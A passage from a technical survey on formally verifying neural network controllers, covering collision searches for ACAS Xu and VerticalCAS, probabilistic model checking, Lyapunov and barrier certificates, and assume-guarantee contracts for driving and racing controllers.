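3. It keeps the states in which a network really would have given that advisory, and repeats from there.

If the backward search reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a collision course for the rounded system. If every branch runs out of predecessors, no collision course of any length exists for that system. In theory, a branch could go back forever without reaching a starting state, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

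The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. A collision in the rounded system might not happen in the real one, so Bak and Tran replayed the starting states without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. When a replay is safe, their method halves the rounding steps and tries again. They prove that this process ends either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe.

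| Speeds (ft/s) | Rounding of positions and speeds | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship 100–1,200, intruder 0–1,200 | 500 ft, 100 ft/s | 1,267,200 | Collisions, usually within a minute |
| Ownship 1,000–1,200, intruder 0–1,200 | 250 ft, 50 ft/s | 3.7 million | Safe, about 32 minutes |
| Ownship 200, intruder 185 | 250 ft, speeds fixed | 38,400 | Safe, 61 seconds |

Bak and Tran describe four collisions. In one, a slow ownship begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but still collides with it. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the ownship flies at 964 feet per second, just below the range they had proved safe. The fourth takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before impact, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a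 strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π.

The 159-second case is the clearest interaction failure of the four, if Bak and Tran's diagnosis is right. The angles −π and π describe the same direction, so the code that computes the angle is correct, but the network receives two very different numbers in successive seconds. They call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. The slow-ownship case is an interaction between controller and plant, because turning at once is reasonable and the collision results from how range, speed and turn rate combine. The pursuit from behind looks more like a bad decision, which a stricter requirement on single decisions could have ruled out. Bak and Tran don't attribute any of the collisions to switching among the networks, although their search covers switching.

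Some of these would have been hard to find by random testing. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would contain none. The fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second. Designers also usually judge such systems by simulation, comparing the number of near misses with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

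The safe verdicts need more careful interpretation than the collisions. They apply to the rounded system, so they cover a real aircraft only if its software rounds in the same way. The verification also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision circle in half a second, so a collision could in principle occur between two checks.

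The backward search was much faster than an earlier forward search on HorizontalCAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu with smaller networks and fixed speeds. The forward search divided the problem into 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's backward search took 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, which could amount to about two hours of processor time. However, the forward search covered the networks without rounding, and it can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots.

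With rounding, an unreadable network is no longer an obstacle, because its size and type don't matter, but the number of states still is. If a third aircraft joined the encounter, a collision between two of them would not determine where the third one was. At the coarse rounding, its possible positions, headings and speeds would multiply the 1.27 million pieces by more than 100 million.

### Controllers that act at random

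Some trained controllers, or policies, output a probability for each action and then draw one at random. For these it is more useful to ask how likely a failure is than whether one is possible. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answer this for policies in a finite environment. Their program starts at the initial state, asks the network for its probabilities, and adds every state that an action with non-zero probability can lead to. It repeats this until no new state appears. The probability of moving from s to s' is

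P(s, s') = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s')

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and T(s, a, s') is the probability that this action leads to s'. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that route contributes 0.06. The result is a Markov chain, a finite model in which every step has a known probability, and a standard model checker can compute how likely the chain is to reach a bad state.

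A model that leaves out unlikely actions can miss collisions. For a climbing game with falling objects, Gross and Spieker also tried a simpler check that assumes the policy always takes its most likely action. This check built 8,192 states and gave a collision probability of 0. With the probabilities the policy actually uses, the model had 40,960 states and the collision probability was 1. That doesn't necessarily mean the risk at each step is high, because without a time limit even a tiny risk that keeps recurring adds up to certainty.

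The larger model took 1,313 seconds to build, or about 31 states per second. Building the same states without querying the policy took 0.4 seconds, so the queries seem to account for nearly all of the time. At 31 states per second, a grid of 10⁸ cells would take over a month. Another test, with one agent and two moving obstacles on a grid, had 15,625 states, or 25³, as expected for three objects on 25 squares. A fourth object would multiply that by 25. The method also requires discrete states and a policy without memory.

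*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the idea to continuous states by grouping them. The policy may choose the same action with different probabilities in different states of a group, so each transition in the model has an interval of probabilities instead of a single value. Taking the worst value from every interval gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. If the true risk is 1% per step but the interval runs from 1% to 3%, the true risk over ten steps is 9.6% and the bound is 26.3%. Splitting the groups narrows the intervals but makes the model larger.

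A probabilistic model of VerticalCAS could estimate how often pilots would cause a violation, rather than show only that some pilot can. The engineer would first need trustworthy probabilities for how pilots respond, including the chance that several responses go wrong together.

### Proof from a single step

An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters. If an invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for any length of time, and there is no need to check every cell. For the single altitude controller, the interval [−1, 1] is an invariant, and a solver can check this with one copy of the network, however long the aircraft flies.

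The two controllers together have no bounded invariant except zero on its own, because any other deviation grows without limit.

Engineers usually describe an invariant with a function, called a certificate, that assigns a number to every state. A barrier certificate is below a threshold at the starting states and above it at the unsafe ones, and no step takes it from below the threshold to above it. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, which also proves that the system settles. For the single controller, V(x) = x² works because each step reduces it to 4% of its previous value. Li and colleagues show how to check that V falls by using α,β-CROWN to bound V(x) − V(x') over a region, where x' is the state after one step.

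Certificates for separate controllers don't automatically combine. Each altitude controller has the certificate x² when it acts alone, but when both act together, x² grows by a factor of 1.96 each step. A shared certificate helps when controllers take turns, because a function that decreases under every controller also decreases under any order of switching. In the switching example, a² + 5b² decreases whenever N₁ acts, and 5a² + b² decreases whenever N₂ acts. But no single function can prove that the state stays bounded under both, because alternating between them makes the state grow without limit.

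Induction over k steps can prove a property that is true but isn't an invariant. The verifier shows that the property holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever it has held in k successive states, it holds in the next one. For example, the property might be that a stays between −2 and 2 when N₁ runs alone with a and b starting between −1 and 1. The proof fails with k = 1 because the property allows b = 5, which leads to a = 10, although b never gets that large. It succeeds with k = 2 because every step of N₁ sets b to zero, so a is zero after two steps. The drawback is that the solver again needs k copies of the network.

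### Certificates for a docking spacecraft

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a spacecraft docking task with four state variables and the same distance-dependent speed limit as the competition task that nobody has fully solved. The trained controllers needed about 50 steps or more to dock, too many to verify by unrolling. The spacecraft often follows a spiral, which makes it hard to find a property that can be proved by induction from one step to the next.

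Simulation also showed that docking was easier to achieve than safety. Six of the seven listed network designs docked in at least 99% of 4,000 runs, but the share of runs that passed the safety check ranged from 5% to 100% among those six.

Their certificate V is itself a small network, and it has to satisfy three conditions for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state
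- from every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, one step lowers V by at least ε

A run that starts with V at or below β can therefore never reach an unsafe state. V can't fall forever if it has a lower limit, so the run must eventually reach the goal, though this may take a long time. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1, ε to 10⁻⁷ and the value of V in the goal to −10. If V never falls below −10, the conditions alone would allow a run to take up to 110 million steps to reach the goal.

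To find V, they trained the controller and the certificate together and used Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to search for a state that violated a condition. They added nearby states to the training data and repeated the process until Marabou found no violation. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate had two of 30. Even with networks this small, the standard method succeeded only once within its 12-hour limit, for starting positions within one metre of the target in each direction. Fixing the values of V in the goal and unsafe regions in advance made the task easier and extended the range to three metres.

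A chain of controllers can cover starting positions farther from the target. The first controller and its certificate handle the states close to the target. Each later controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous controller's certificate covers. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction and took about 5.7 hours.

The chain can switch safely between its five networks because control passes only inwards. Each certificate guarantees that the spacecraft reaches the next region, and no controller returns it to the previous one. The VerticalCAS networks have no such order, so one advisory can lead to another and then back to the first.

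The result doesn't settle the competition task. In that task, the spacecraft starts roughly 100 metres away and the controller is given in advance, whereas Mandal and colleagues could retrain theirs whenever the proof failed.

### A safe envelope for VerticalCAS

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer take a certificate from existing work on control instead of searching for one. They begin with a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state. In the altitude example, a suitable envelope permits any total correction in the right direction that is at most twice the deviation. No such correction makes the deviation larger, so every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for all time. The single network stays within this envelope, but the pair of networks does not.

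Real envelopes need a proof that handles continuous motion. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving such claims, in the form

start → [(control ; plant)*] safe

The star means "repeated any number of times", and the brackets mean "after every possible run". Once a person has proved this for the envelope with a theorem prover, the only thing left to check is whether the network always chooses a permitted action in the states the invariant covers. This check looks at single decisions, so it needs no unrolling, and it is the only part engineers have to repeat if they retrain the network.

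The conditions are nonlinear, but standard network verifiers accept only linear ones. A car's braking distance, for example, depends on the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight lines and give the resulting linear problem to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a region of possible violations, an exact solver can check whether any of them is real, because the network is linear within that region.

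They applied this to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, larger than the 100-neuron version described earlier. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved that an envelope was safe for this kind of system. The intruder flies level, and the analysis covers altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and values of τ between 6 and 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | First counterexample | Full analysis | Regions with violations |
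|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | Safe | – | 21 min | – |
| DND | Safe | – | 17 min | – |
| DES1500 | Unsafe | 2 min | 5.5 h | 49,428 |
| CL1500 | Unsafe | 5 min | 5.2 h | 34,658 |
| SDES1500 | Unsafe | 58 min | 4.1 h | 5,360 |
| SCL1500 | Unsafe | 22 min | 4.9 h | 11,323 |
| SDES2500 | Unsafe | 83 min | 3.7 h | 5,259 |
| SCL2500 | Unsafe | 32 min | 4.5 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been under an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switches to a descent instruction, and six seconds later the aircraft come too close. The exact solver was necessary for the "do not climb" (DNC) network because the straight-line approximation alone produced false alarms.

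The system can still be unsafe even though two of its networks are safe. After a "do not climb" advisory, the network may issue an advisory that causes one of the six unsafe networks to be used for the next decision. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict", so it can't detect a network that issues this advisory when it should warn the pilot. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found violations for the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks as well.

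These verdicts don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS avoids collisions when the pilot responds at once. The two studies verify different networks and start from different states. Julian and Kochenderfer start every encounter at τ = 40 with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, while Teuber and colleagues start from any state in the invariant. Some of those states may never occur, since the system might not have been ordering a climb in that position. An engineer would have to check whether an encounter can lead to each unsafe state, and could use the thousands of regions in the table as targets for a backward search.

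The envelope is a requirement on single decisions that, unlike the weaker local requirements on each network, is strong enough to imply the requirement on the whole system. Any failure of the loop is then also a failure of an individual network, which existing tools can find. But someone has to know a safe envelope first, and many systems lack the long literature that aviation and cruise control can draw on.

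Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but they found it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. They say the main bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of controllers that are safe without a time limit.

### How large the certified systems are in 2026

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function together for an inverted pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. Some of their Lyapunov functions are zero at the target and positive elsewhere by construction, so the solver only has to prove that the function decreases along the system's trajectories.

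Even if V is proven to fall throughout a box of states, the box may not be an invariant, because a run could leave it and enter states that haven't been checked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of V in the ring around the box that a run can reach in one step. States in the box with a lower value can't step into the ring, because V would have to rise, so together they form an invariant smaller than the box. For the pendulum, their best design certified on average 132 of the box's 576 square units. They could then enlarge the box without retraining and certify a larger set. For the path-following vehicle, a simple quadratic function ended up with a larger set than any of the neural ones.

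Both plants need an exception near the target, where the decrease in V shrinks towards zero and the solver can't distinguish it from rounding error. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small area around the target, so their check doesn't strictly prove that the system settles at exactly that point. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, prove stability near the target separately, using a linear approximation of the system. They also identify the plant's equations from measurements. Their certificates, too, cover only a bounded region, because no algorithm can decide whether the conditions hold over all states for functions such as the sine.

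A different kind of certificate can work for larger plants. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained and verified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes, not counting compilation. They prove contraction, which means the distance between any two runs shrinks at a guaranteed rate. Each step shrinks this distance to a fifth for the single altitude controller but increases it by 40% for the pair.

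The proof depends on a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are known only to lie within intervals. Checking every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ cases, but a theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That number doubles with every added variable, so 20 variables would need about a million cases. The guarantee applies only while both runs stay inside the verified region. A contraction region isn't necessarily invariant, so removing the time limit also requires proving that no run leaves it.

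All of these results concern a single controller and its plant. Verifying several interacting agents requires either a certificate for their joint state or a way to combine their separate certificates.

### When the search for a certificate fails

Every safe system has at least one invariant, the set of states it can reach from its starting states. That set may be too complicated for any formula or small network to describe. So a failed search for an invariant can mean that the system is unsafe, that the chosen type of certificate can't express the invariant, that training didn't find it, or that the solver ran out of time.

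Mandal and colleagues provide direct evidence that a failed search for a certificate proves little about the controller. For starting positions up to four metres away, all five attempts to find a single certificate timed out with both the standard and the improved method, but the chain of certificates covered the same region and much more. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum experiments, one design failed in one of five runs that differed only in their random seed.

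A solver can find a concrete counterexample to a certificate even when the system is safe. For example, suppose a and b in N₁ start between −1 and 1. The solver would report that this starting square is not an invariant, because b = 1 leads to a = 2. But the system is safe, and a wider box, with a between −2 and 2, is an invariant.

Only a run from a permitted starting state to an unsafe state proves that the system is unsafe. The state where a certificate fails is a sensible place to start looking for one, searching forwards to check whether it leads to an unsafe state and backwards to check whether the system can reach it from a permitted start. For the two altitude controllers, any attempt to certify [−1, 1] fails at x = 1. This is a permitted starting state, and the run from it violates the property.

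## Dividing the proof among the components

The methods described so far verify the closed loop as a whole, so the work grows quickly as components are added. An engineer can instead prove a property of each component separately and then show that these properties together make the whole system safe. Separate proofs were not enough for the two altitude controllers, because neither covered how one controller affects the other.

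A contract fills this gap by stating what a component may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. For two components C₁ and C₂ with assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂, the assume-guarantee rule says that the whole system satisfies its requirement Φ if

1. C₁ keeps G₁ whenever A₁ holds,
2. C₂ keeps G₂ whenever A₂ holds,
3. G₂ implies A₁, and G₁ implies A₂,
4. G₁, G₂ and the plant's laws together imply Φ.

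Only conditions 1 and 2 involve the networks, and each involves just one network. If each network has 100 ReLUs, the worst case falls from 2²⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons to twice 2¹⁰⁰.

### When each component relies on the other

Condition 3 can be circular, and then the rule as stated is wrong. Suppose each altitude controller copies the other's correction, and each contract guarantees that its controller never corrects by more than 1 if the other never does. Both controllers satisfy their contracts. But if the copying is instantaneous, both can output 5, since each is still copying the other. Both assumptions are false in that run, so neither controller breaks its contract, yet both guarantees fail.

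The remedy is to order the assumptions and guarantees in time. For example, if each controller copies the other's previous correction and both start at zero, the contract for each can be "if the other controller has stayed within 1 at every earlier step, this one stays within 1 at the current step". If a correction ever exceeded 1, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both controllers would have stayed within 1 until then, so the contract rules that step out.

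This argument doesn't work for guarantees that something eventually happens. Two drivers at a junction may each promise to go eventually, provided the other does. If both wait forever, neither breaks their promise, and there is no first step at which anything goes wrong.

### What local checking costs

Suppose the two altitude controllers apply corrections of g₁ and g₂ times the deviation. As before, the loop settles exactly when g₁ + g₂ lies strictly between 0 and 2. A local contract can't refer to this sum, because the engineer has to check each controller without the other. But it can require each gain to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which keeps the sum in the required range.

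A network verifier can check this for each decision separately. The correction u must lie between 0 and −x, whether x is positive or negative. The network with gain 1.2 fails at x = 1, where u = −1.2. The check also applies to a network whose gain varies with x, because two corrections of at most x each can take the deviation no farther than −x.

The contract rejects the failing pair with gains 1.2 and 1.2. It also rejects a pair with gains 1.2 and 0.5, even though that loop, x' = −0.7x, settles.

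If gains can't be negative, the stable pairs fill a triangle of area 2 and the pairs the contract accepts fill a square of area 1, so the contract rejects half of the stable pairs. An uneven contract, such as at most 1.3 for one controller and 0.7 for the other, accepts the pair 1.2 and 0.5 but rejects other stable pairs. No such split accepts more than half of the triangle. With n controllers, the largest share of stable combinations such a contract can accept is n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three controllers and 0.04% for ten.

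Designers who know the contract in advance can choose gains that satisfy it, so the contract may be easy to meet in a new system. It is harder to meet when the controllers already exist and nobody wants to retrain them.

### Cruise control and lane keeping

*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called CoCoSaFe and applies contracts to two driving functions that run at the same time. Adaptive cruise control sets the car's acceleration, and lane keeping sets the curvature κ of its path (one divided by the radius of the turn).

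The functions interact because the car's sideways motion depends on its speed. In their model, the car's heading changes at the rate v·κ, where v is the speed. The tyres also limit how fast the car can take a curve:

v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.8. The limit is 130 km/h at a curvature of 0.006 per metre, 41 km/h at 0.06 and 26 km/h at 0.15, the tightest turn allowed.

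Cruise control may assume that the curvature stays within its permitted range, and must respect this speed limit. Lane keeping may assume a speed between 1 and 130 km/h. Each function relies on the other, but Nenchev and colleagues argue that the reasoning isn't circular, because the two sets of conditions overlap only in the permitted ranges of speed and curvature. A simple limiter on the steering output can also enforce the curvature range without assuming anything about speed.

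The next step is to compute a safe set for each function. For cruise control, this is the set of speeds and gaps from which some permitted acceleration keeps the car safe whatever the car in front does within its own limits. This set depends on the curvature, so ten versions were computed, each taking up to six minutes. Another 13 sets were computed for lane keeping at different speeds.

A bounded model checker then verifies that, from every state in the safe set, running the controller's C++ code once leads to a next state that is also in the set. One control step is enough because the safe set acts as an invariant. The bound applies to loops inside the program. The checker also reports ordinary programming errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

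| Controller | Function | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | Cruise control | Violation | 3.0 min |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Cruise control | Violation | 5.1 min |
| Model-predictive | Cruise control | Safe | 6.1 min |
| Neural network | Cruise control | Violation | 21.4 min |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | Violation | 2.5 min |
| Stanley (geometric) | Lane keeping | Violation | 4.9 min |
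| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | Safe | 7.8 min |

The two controllers that passed choose each action by solving an optimisation problem that contains the specification's limits. The Stanley controller also passed after a change to one tuning parameter.

The neural network has only 30 hidden neurons, but the model checker still reached its one-hour limit when it tried to analyse the network as ordinary code. Nenchev and colleagues therefore divided this check into three steps:

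1. They ran the model checker on the real network and its surrounding code for two individual states.
2. They replaced the network with one that has three hidden neurons and random weights, and checked the surrounding code for all states.
3. They gave the real network to Marabou, the network solver mentioned earlier, which found the violation in about a minute.

The second step relies on the surrounding code behaving the same way with both networks. If the code reserved memory for only 20 neurons, the small network would fit and the real one would not, so only the first step could expose the bug. But the first step covers only two states, and the specification excludes one of them, a stationary car with no gap to the car in front.

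In every violation, one controller fails at its own task, and none of the counterexamples needs both functions to be running. The cruise controllers brake too little when the car in front brakes, and the lane-keeping controllers steer too little at high speed. The neural network brakes almost as hard as it is allowed to, but this is slightly too little at the edge of the largest possible safe set. So the violations don't mean that the controllers would crash in ordinary traffic.

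The contract may also leave a gap when the curvature changes, because the check Nenchev and colleagues describe seems to use the same curvature for the current state and the next one. A car travelling at 130 km/h in a gentle curve can't slow to 26 km/h in one 0.2-second step. At the maximum braking of 4 m/s², this takes about seven seconds. Either the car must never exceed 26 km/h, or the contract must also limit how quickly lane keeping can tighten the turn. Nenchev and colleagues acknowledge that the speed limit is restrictive if the controller can't see the road ahead, and they suggest adding a preview of several steps.

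### One segment of track at a time

A proof can also follow the order in which controllers take over from one another. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car that navigates with LiDAR, using laser beams to measure distances to the walls. The track can contain five kinds of segment in any order: straights, and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

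Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in the exit region lies in the entry region of whatever segment comes next.

Together these cover a track of any length, although no calculation spans more than one segment. The argument is not circular, because each segment relies only on the one before it.

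We can apply the same method to the two networks from the earlier switching example. One sets a' = 2b and b' = 0, and the other sets a' = 0 and b' = 2a. Suppose they may switch at every step, and let the shared region be |a| ≤ A and |b| ≤ B. The first network keeps the state in this region only if A ≥ 2B, and the second only if B ≥ 2A, so A and B must both be zero. The proof fails, correctly reflecting the interaction failure. If each network has to run for at least two steps before a switch, both variables reach zero by then and the proof succeeds. The contract then has to include this minimum running time.

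In the car, another network decides which controller to use, and it can be wrong because a sharp turn looks like a straight until its corner comes within the LiDAR's five-metre range. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the car reaches the exit region with all the networks running together, even when the wrong controller is active for a while. They therefore don't have to specify what the choosing network should output, but the proof for one segment involves the controllers for the others.

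They obtained the regions automatically with a program that simulates the car from random states, records where it ends up, and looks for the smallest boxes consistent with those runs. The resulting entry region is eight centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres wide, and the car's heading can vary by only about a third of a degree in total. The verifier used slightly larger regions to leave room for over-approximation. The proof can start from such a narrow region because the car returns to it at the end of every segment.

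The proofs for the turns still took a lot of computing. The controllers act every 0.1 seconds, so a car moving at 2.4 metres per second can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before they respond. To cover this, Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry region for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Pieces took between 6 and 12 hours on average, for a total of about 36,500 hours across the four turns, or 19 days on all 80 cores of their machine. Without the timing uncertainty, 20 pieces per turn were enough and the total was about 208 hours.

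Propagating sets through the networks took only about 5% of that verification time. Most of the rest seems to have gone into analyzing the car's motion and the LiDAR, since a beam that might hit either of two walls splits the analysis into separate cases. The analysis used 21 beams instead of the real sensor's 1,081 because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of beams.

Training also became easier. Two controllers were enough for all five kinds of segment, because mirroring the inputs lets a right-turn controller handle left turns, and the 90-degree controller also handles straights. Single networks trained for an entire track never completed a lap, even with up to four times as many neurons per layer. But Ivanov and colleagues had to repeat the whole procedure three or four times with different rewards before the verification succeeded. The proof covers only these five shapes,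 so a 100-degree turn would need a new proof.

### A program that calls a network

Many learned controllers sit inside ordinary software that prepares the network's inputs and acts on its outputs. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues connect an analyser for programs to one for networks. When the program analyser reaches a call to the network, it passes bounds on the inputs to the network analyser. The network analyser returns the outputs possible within those bounds, and the program analysis continues from there. This exchange repeats each time the program's main loop calls the network.

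The tools in effect derive a contract as they run. The input bounds are its assumption and the output bounds are its guarantee.

The test system is Racetrack, in which a car moves across a grid towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. About 400 lines of C code move the car, and a network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer chooses its acceleration. To make the problem harder, the program may ignore the network's choice at any step unless the car is close to an obstacle. The analysis covers 50 steps, so there are too many possible runs to list.

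On the smallest map, the combined analysis proved that the car reaches the goal without crashing from 216 of the 233 possible starting cells. Each cell took about 15 minutes on average. Christakis and colleagues also tried a contract that guarantees nothing about the network, so the program analyser had to assume that the network might return anything. This contract is sound, but with it the analyser couldn't even rule out a crash from any starting cell on any of the three maps.

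The form of the guarantee also affects how many cases the program analyser must consider. Suppose the network can choose only moves 1 and 7. If the tools can exchange only intervals, the analyser receives "1 to 7" and has to consider five moves that the network never makes. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can keep the two moves separate. The same problem would arise with VerticalCAS if the only possible advisories were "climb" and "descend" but the interval between their numbers also included "clear of conflict".

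Christakis and colleagues also tested a program that guards against bad decisions by the network. Before each move, it calls the network extra times to simulate the next steps, and it reverses the acceleration if the simulation predicts a crash. With three extra calls, the analysis time for the smallest map rose from about 2.5 to 9.5 hours. Some starting cells that had failed became provable, but a few that had been provable with one extra call no longer were. They attribute these losses to the added complexity, so a safeguard can make a system harder to verify even when it makes it more robust.

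### Between the camera and the controller

Contracts are hardest to write where a network interprets images. Nenchev and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming perfect perception. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied the problem using TaxiNet, a network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing.

One of their methods leaves the network out and works backwards from the safety property to the assumption that the network would have to meet. The single altitude controller shows how this works. Suppose it receives an estimate e instead of the true deviation x, so the loop becomes x' = x − 1.2e, and x must stay between −2 and 2. The estimate is then acceptable exactly when

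(x − 2)/1.2 ≤ e ≤ (x + 2)/1.2

At x = 0, the estimate can be anything from −1.67 to 1.67. At x = 2, it can be anything from 0 to 3.33, so the network may be quite wrong about the size of the deviation but must not put the aircraft on the wrong side of its assigned altitude. These ranges are more useful than a single error limit, which would have to be 1.33 everywhere, although an underestimate of 2 does no harm at x = 2.

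Obtaining this assumption did not require defining a correct image interpretation, but proving that a camera network meets the assumption still requires an exact model of the camera's images, which nobody has.

Another method replaces the camera and network with a probabilistic summary. Engineers run the network on labelled images and record how often it gives each estimate for each true position. The model draws its estimates at random from this table, so the closed loop becomes a Markov chain that a probabilistic model checker can analyse. The size of the network no longer affects the difficulty of the analysis, but the result is an estimated probability of failure, and its accuracy depends on how closely the labelled images resemble the ones the aircraft will encounter.

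Such a summary can also miss the most important interaction. Suppose the altitude estimate has the wrong sign in 1% of images. Each wrong sign multiplies the deviation by 2.2, so three in a row take it from 0.2 to 2.13, past the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance of three wrong signs in a row is one in a million. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so fog or a shadow that causes one error will probably still be there at the next step, and the chance could approach 1%. These two cases look the same in a table that records each image separately.

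### Where the contracts come from

Most of the contracts above describe limits that come from the plant, such as the grip of the tyres or the position of a car at the end of a turn, rather than how a network should do its task. A person can know those limits without knowing how to drive the car, so they can be specified even though Kästner and colleagues' argument about missing specifications seems to rule out contracts for networks altogether.

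Perception is the exception, because its contract has to connect the output to what is really there. In the debris-removal project mentioned earlier, Farrell and colleagues report that engineers formalised 20 requirements for an existing robot. One requires the robot to generate a valid point cloud, the set of measured points it uses to find a place to grip. Software can check that a point cloud is well formed, but a well-formed one may still show the object in the wrong place.

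Deriving contracts automatically is possible but not easy. Ivanov and colleagues point out that turning a requirement on the loop into one on the network is essentially the same problem as finding an invariant.

Guessing a contract is safe, however, as long as a verifier checks the guess. Ivanov and colleagues take their regions from simulations, which can't prove that a region covers every behaviour. If a region misses some behaviour, the proof fails, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the result unsound.

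An engineer can also derive one component's contract from another component's actual behaviour. For the altitude controllers, a solver can establish that the first network's gain is 1.2, which leaves just under 0.8 for the second. A second network with a gain of 0.5 passes and one with a gain of 1.2 fails, so this procedure accepts the harmless pair and still rejects the dangerous one. But the controllers are no longer independent. If the first manufacturer retrains its network and the gain rises to 1.6, the second controller's old proof is no longer enough. Under the fixed contract, each manufacturer could update its controller without consulting the other, which is one of the main benefits that Nenchev and colleagues claim for software updates across large fleets of cars.

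### Failures outside the interface

A failed contract check shows that a component violates its contract, but not that the system fails. The verifier returns the same local counterexample, x = 1 and u = −1.2, for a pair of controllers with gains 1.2 and 1.2 and for a pair with gains 1.2 and 0.5. The engineer has to run each pair from that state to learn that the first diverges and the second settles. Contracts therefore help locate possible interaction failures, but only running the whole system can confirm one.

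A successful proof excludes every interaction failure that the model can represent, provided the contracts mention every way the components affect each other. Contracts can easily omit one. Suppose both altitude controllers have gains of 0.9, and another supplier adds a third with a gain of 0.5. All three gains are below 1, but the total is 2.3 and the deviation grows by 30% at each step. The contract for two controllers depended on nothing else acting on the altitude, but did not state this condition.

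The cruise-control contract has a similar omission. Its speed limit allows a curve to use all the tyres' grip, which is gμ, or 7.85 m/s². Braking uses the same grip, and in the usual approximation the total demand is the square root of the sum of the squares of the cornering and braking accelerations. If the car in front slows down and cruise control brakes at 4 m/s² in a curve taken at the speed limit, the tyres would have to supply √(7.85² + 4²) = 8.8 m/s². This exceeds their grip, so the car slides even though both controllers satisfy their contracts.

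This problem can't appear in Nenchev and colleagues' model, because its car always achieves the acceleration that cruise control requests, however sharply it is turning. Lowering the speed limit in curves by about 7% would leave enough grip for full braking without changing the form of the contract. But someone has to notice the problem first, since the verifier would report the original contract as satisfied.

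## Controllers built or translated so that a verifier can use their structure

Most of the contracts described so far came from the physics of the plant. If the controllers had been ordinary programs, engineers could have taken many contracts from the code instead. Here is a program for the altitude example that corrects 0.9 times the deviation x, but never by more than 0.5 in either direction:

```
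gain = 0.9
limit = 0.5
u = -gain * x
if u > limit:  u = limit
if u < -limit: u = -limit
```

A network with two ReLU neurons can compute exactly the same correction:

h₁ = max(0, 0.25 − 0.45x), h₂ = max(0, −1.8x − 1), u = 2h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 0.5

| What a verifier can use | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| A place to divide the proof | The last two lines keep u within the limit, whatever the earlier lines do | None, because u depends on both neurons at once |
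| Questions for predicate abstraction | "Is u above the limit?" | "Is 0.25 − 0.45x positive?", and one such question for every other neuron |
| Named quantities | gain, limit | None; the gain is the product of 2 and 0.45 |

If x lies between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic on the network gives a range for u of −9 to 9, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The true upper limit of 0.5 holds only because the slopes of the two neurons cancel when x is very negative. If training had produced a weight of −0.49 for h₂ instead of −0.5, u would have no upper limit.

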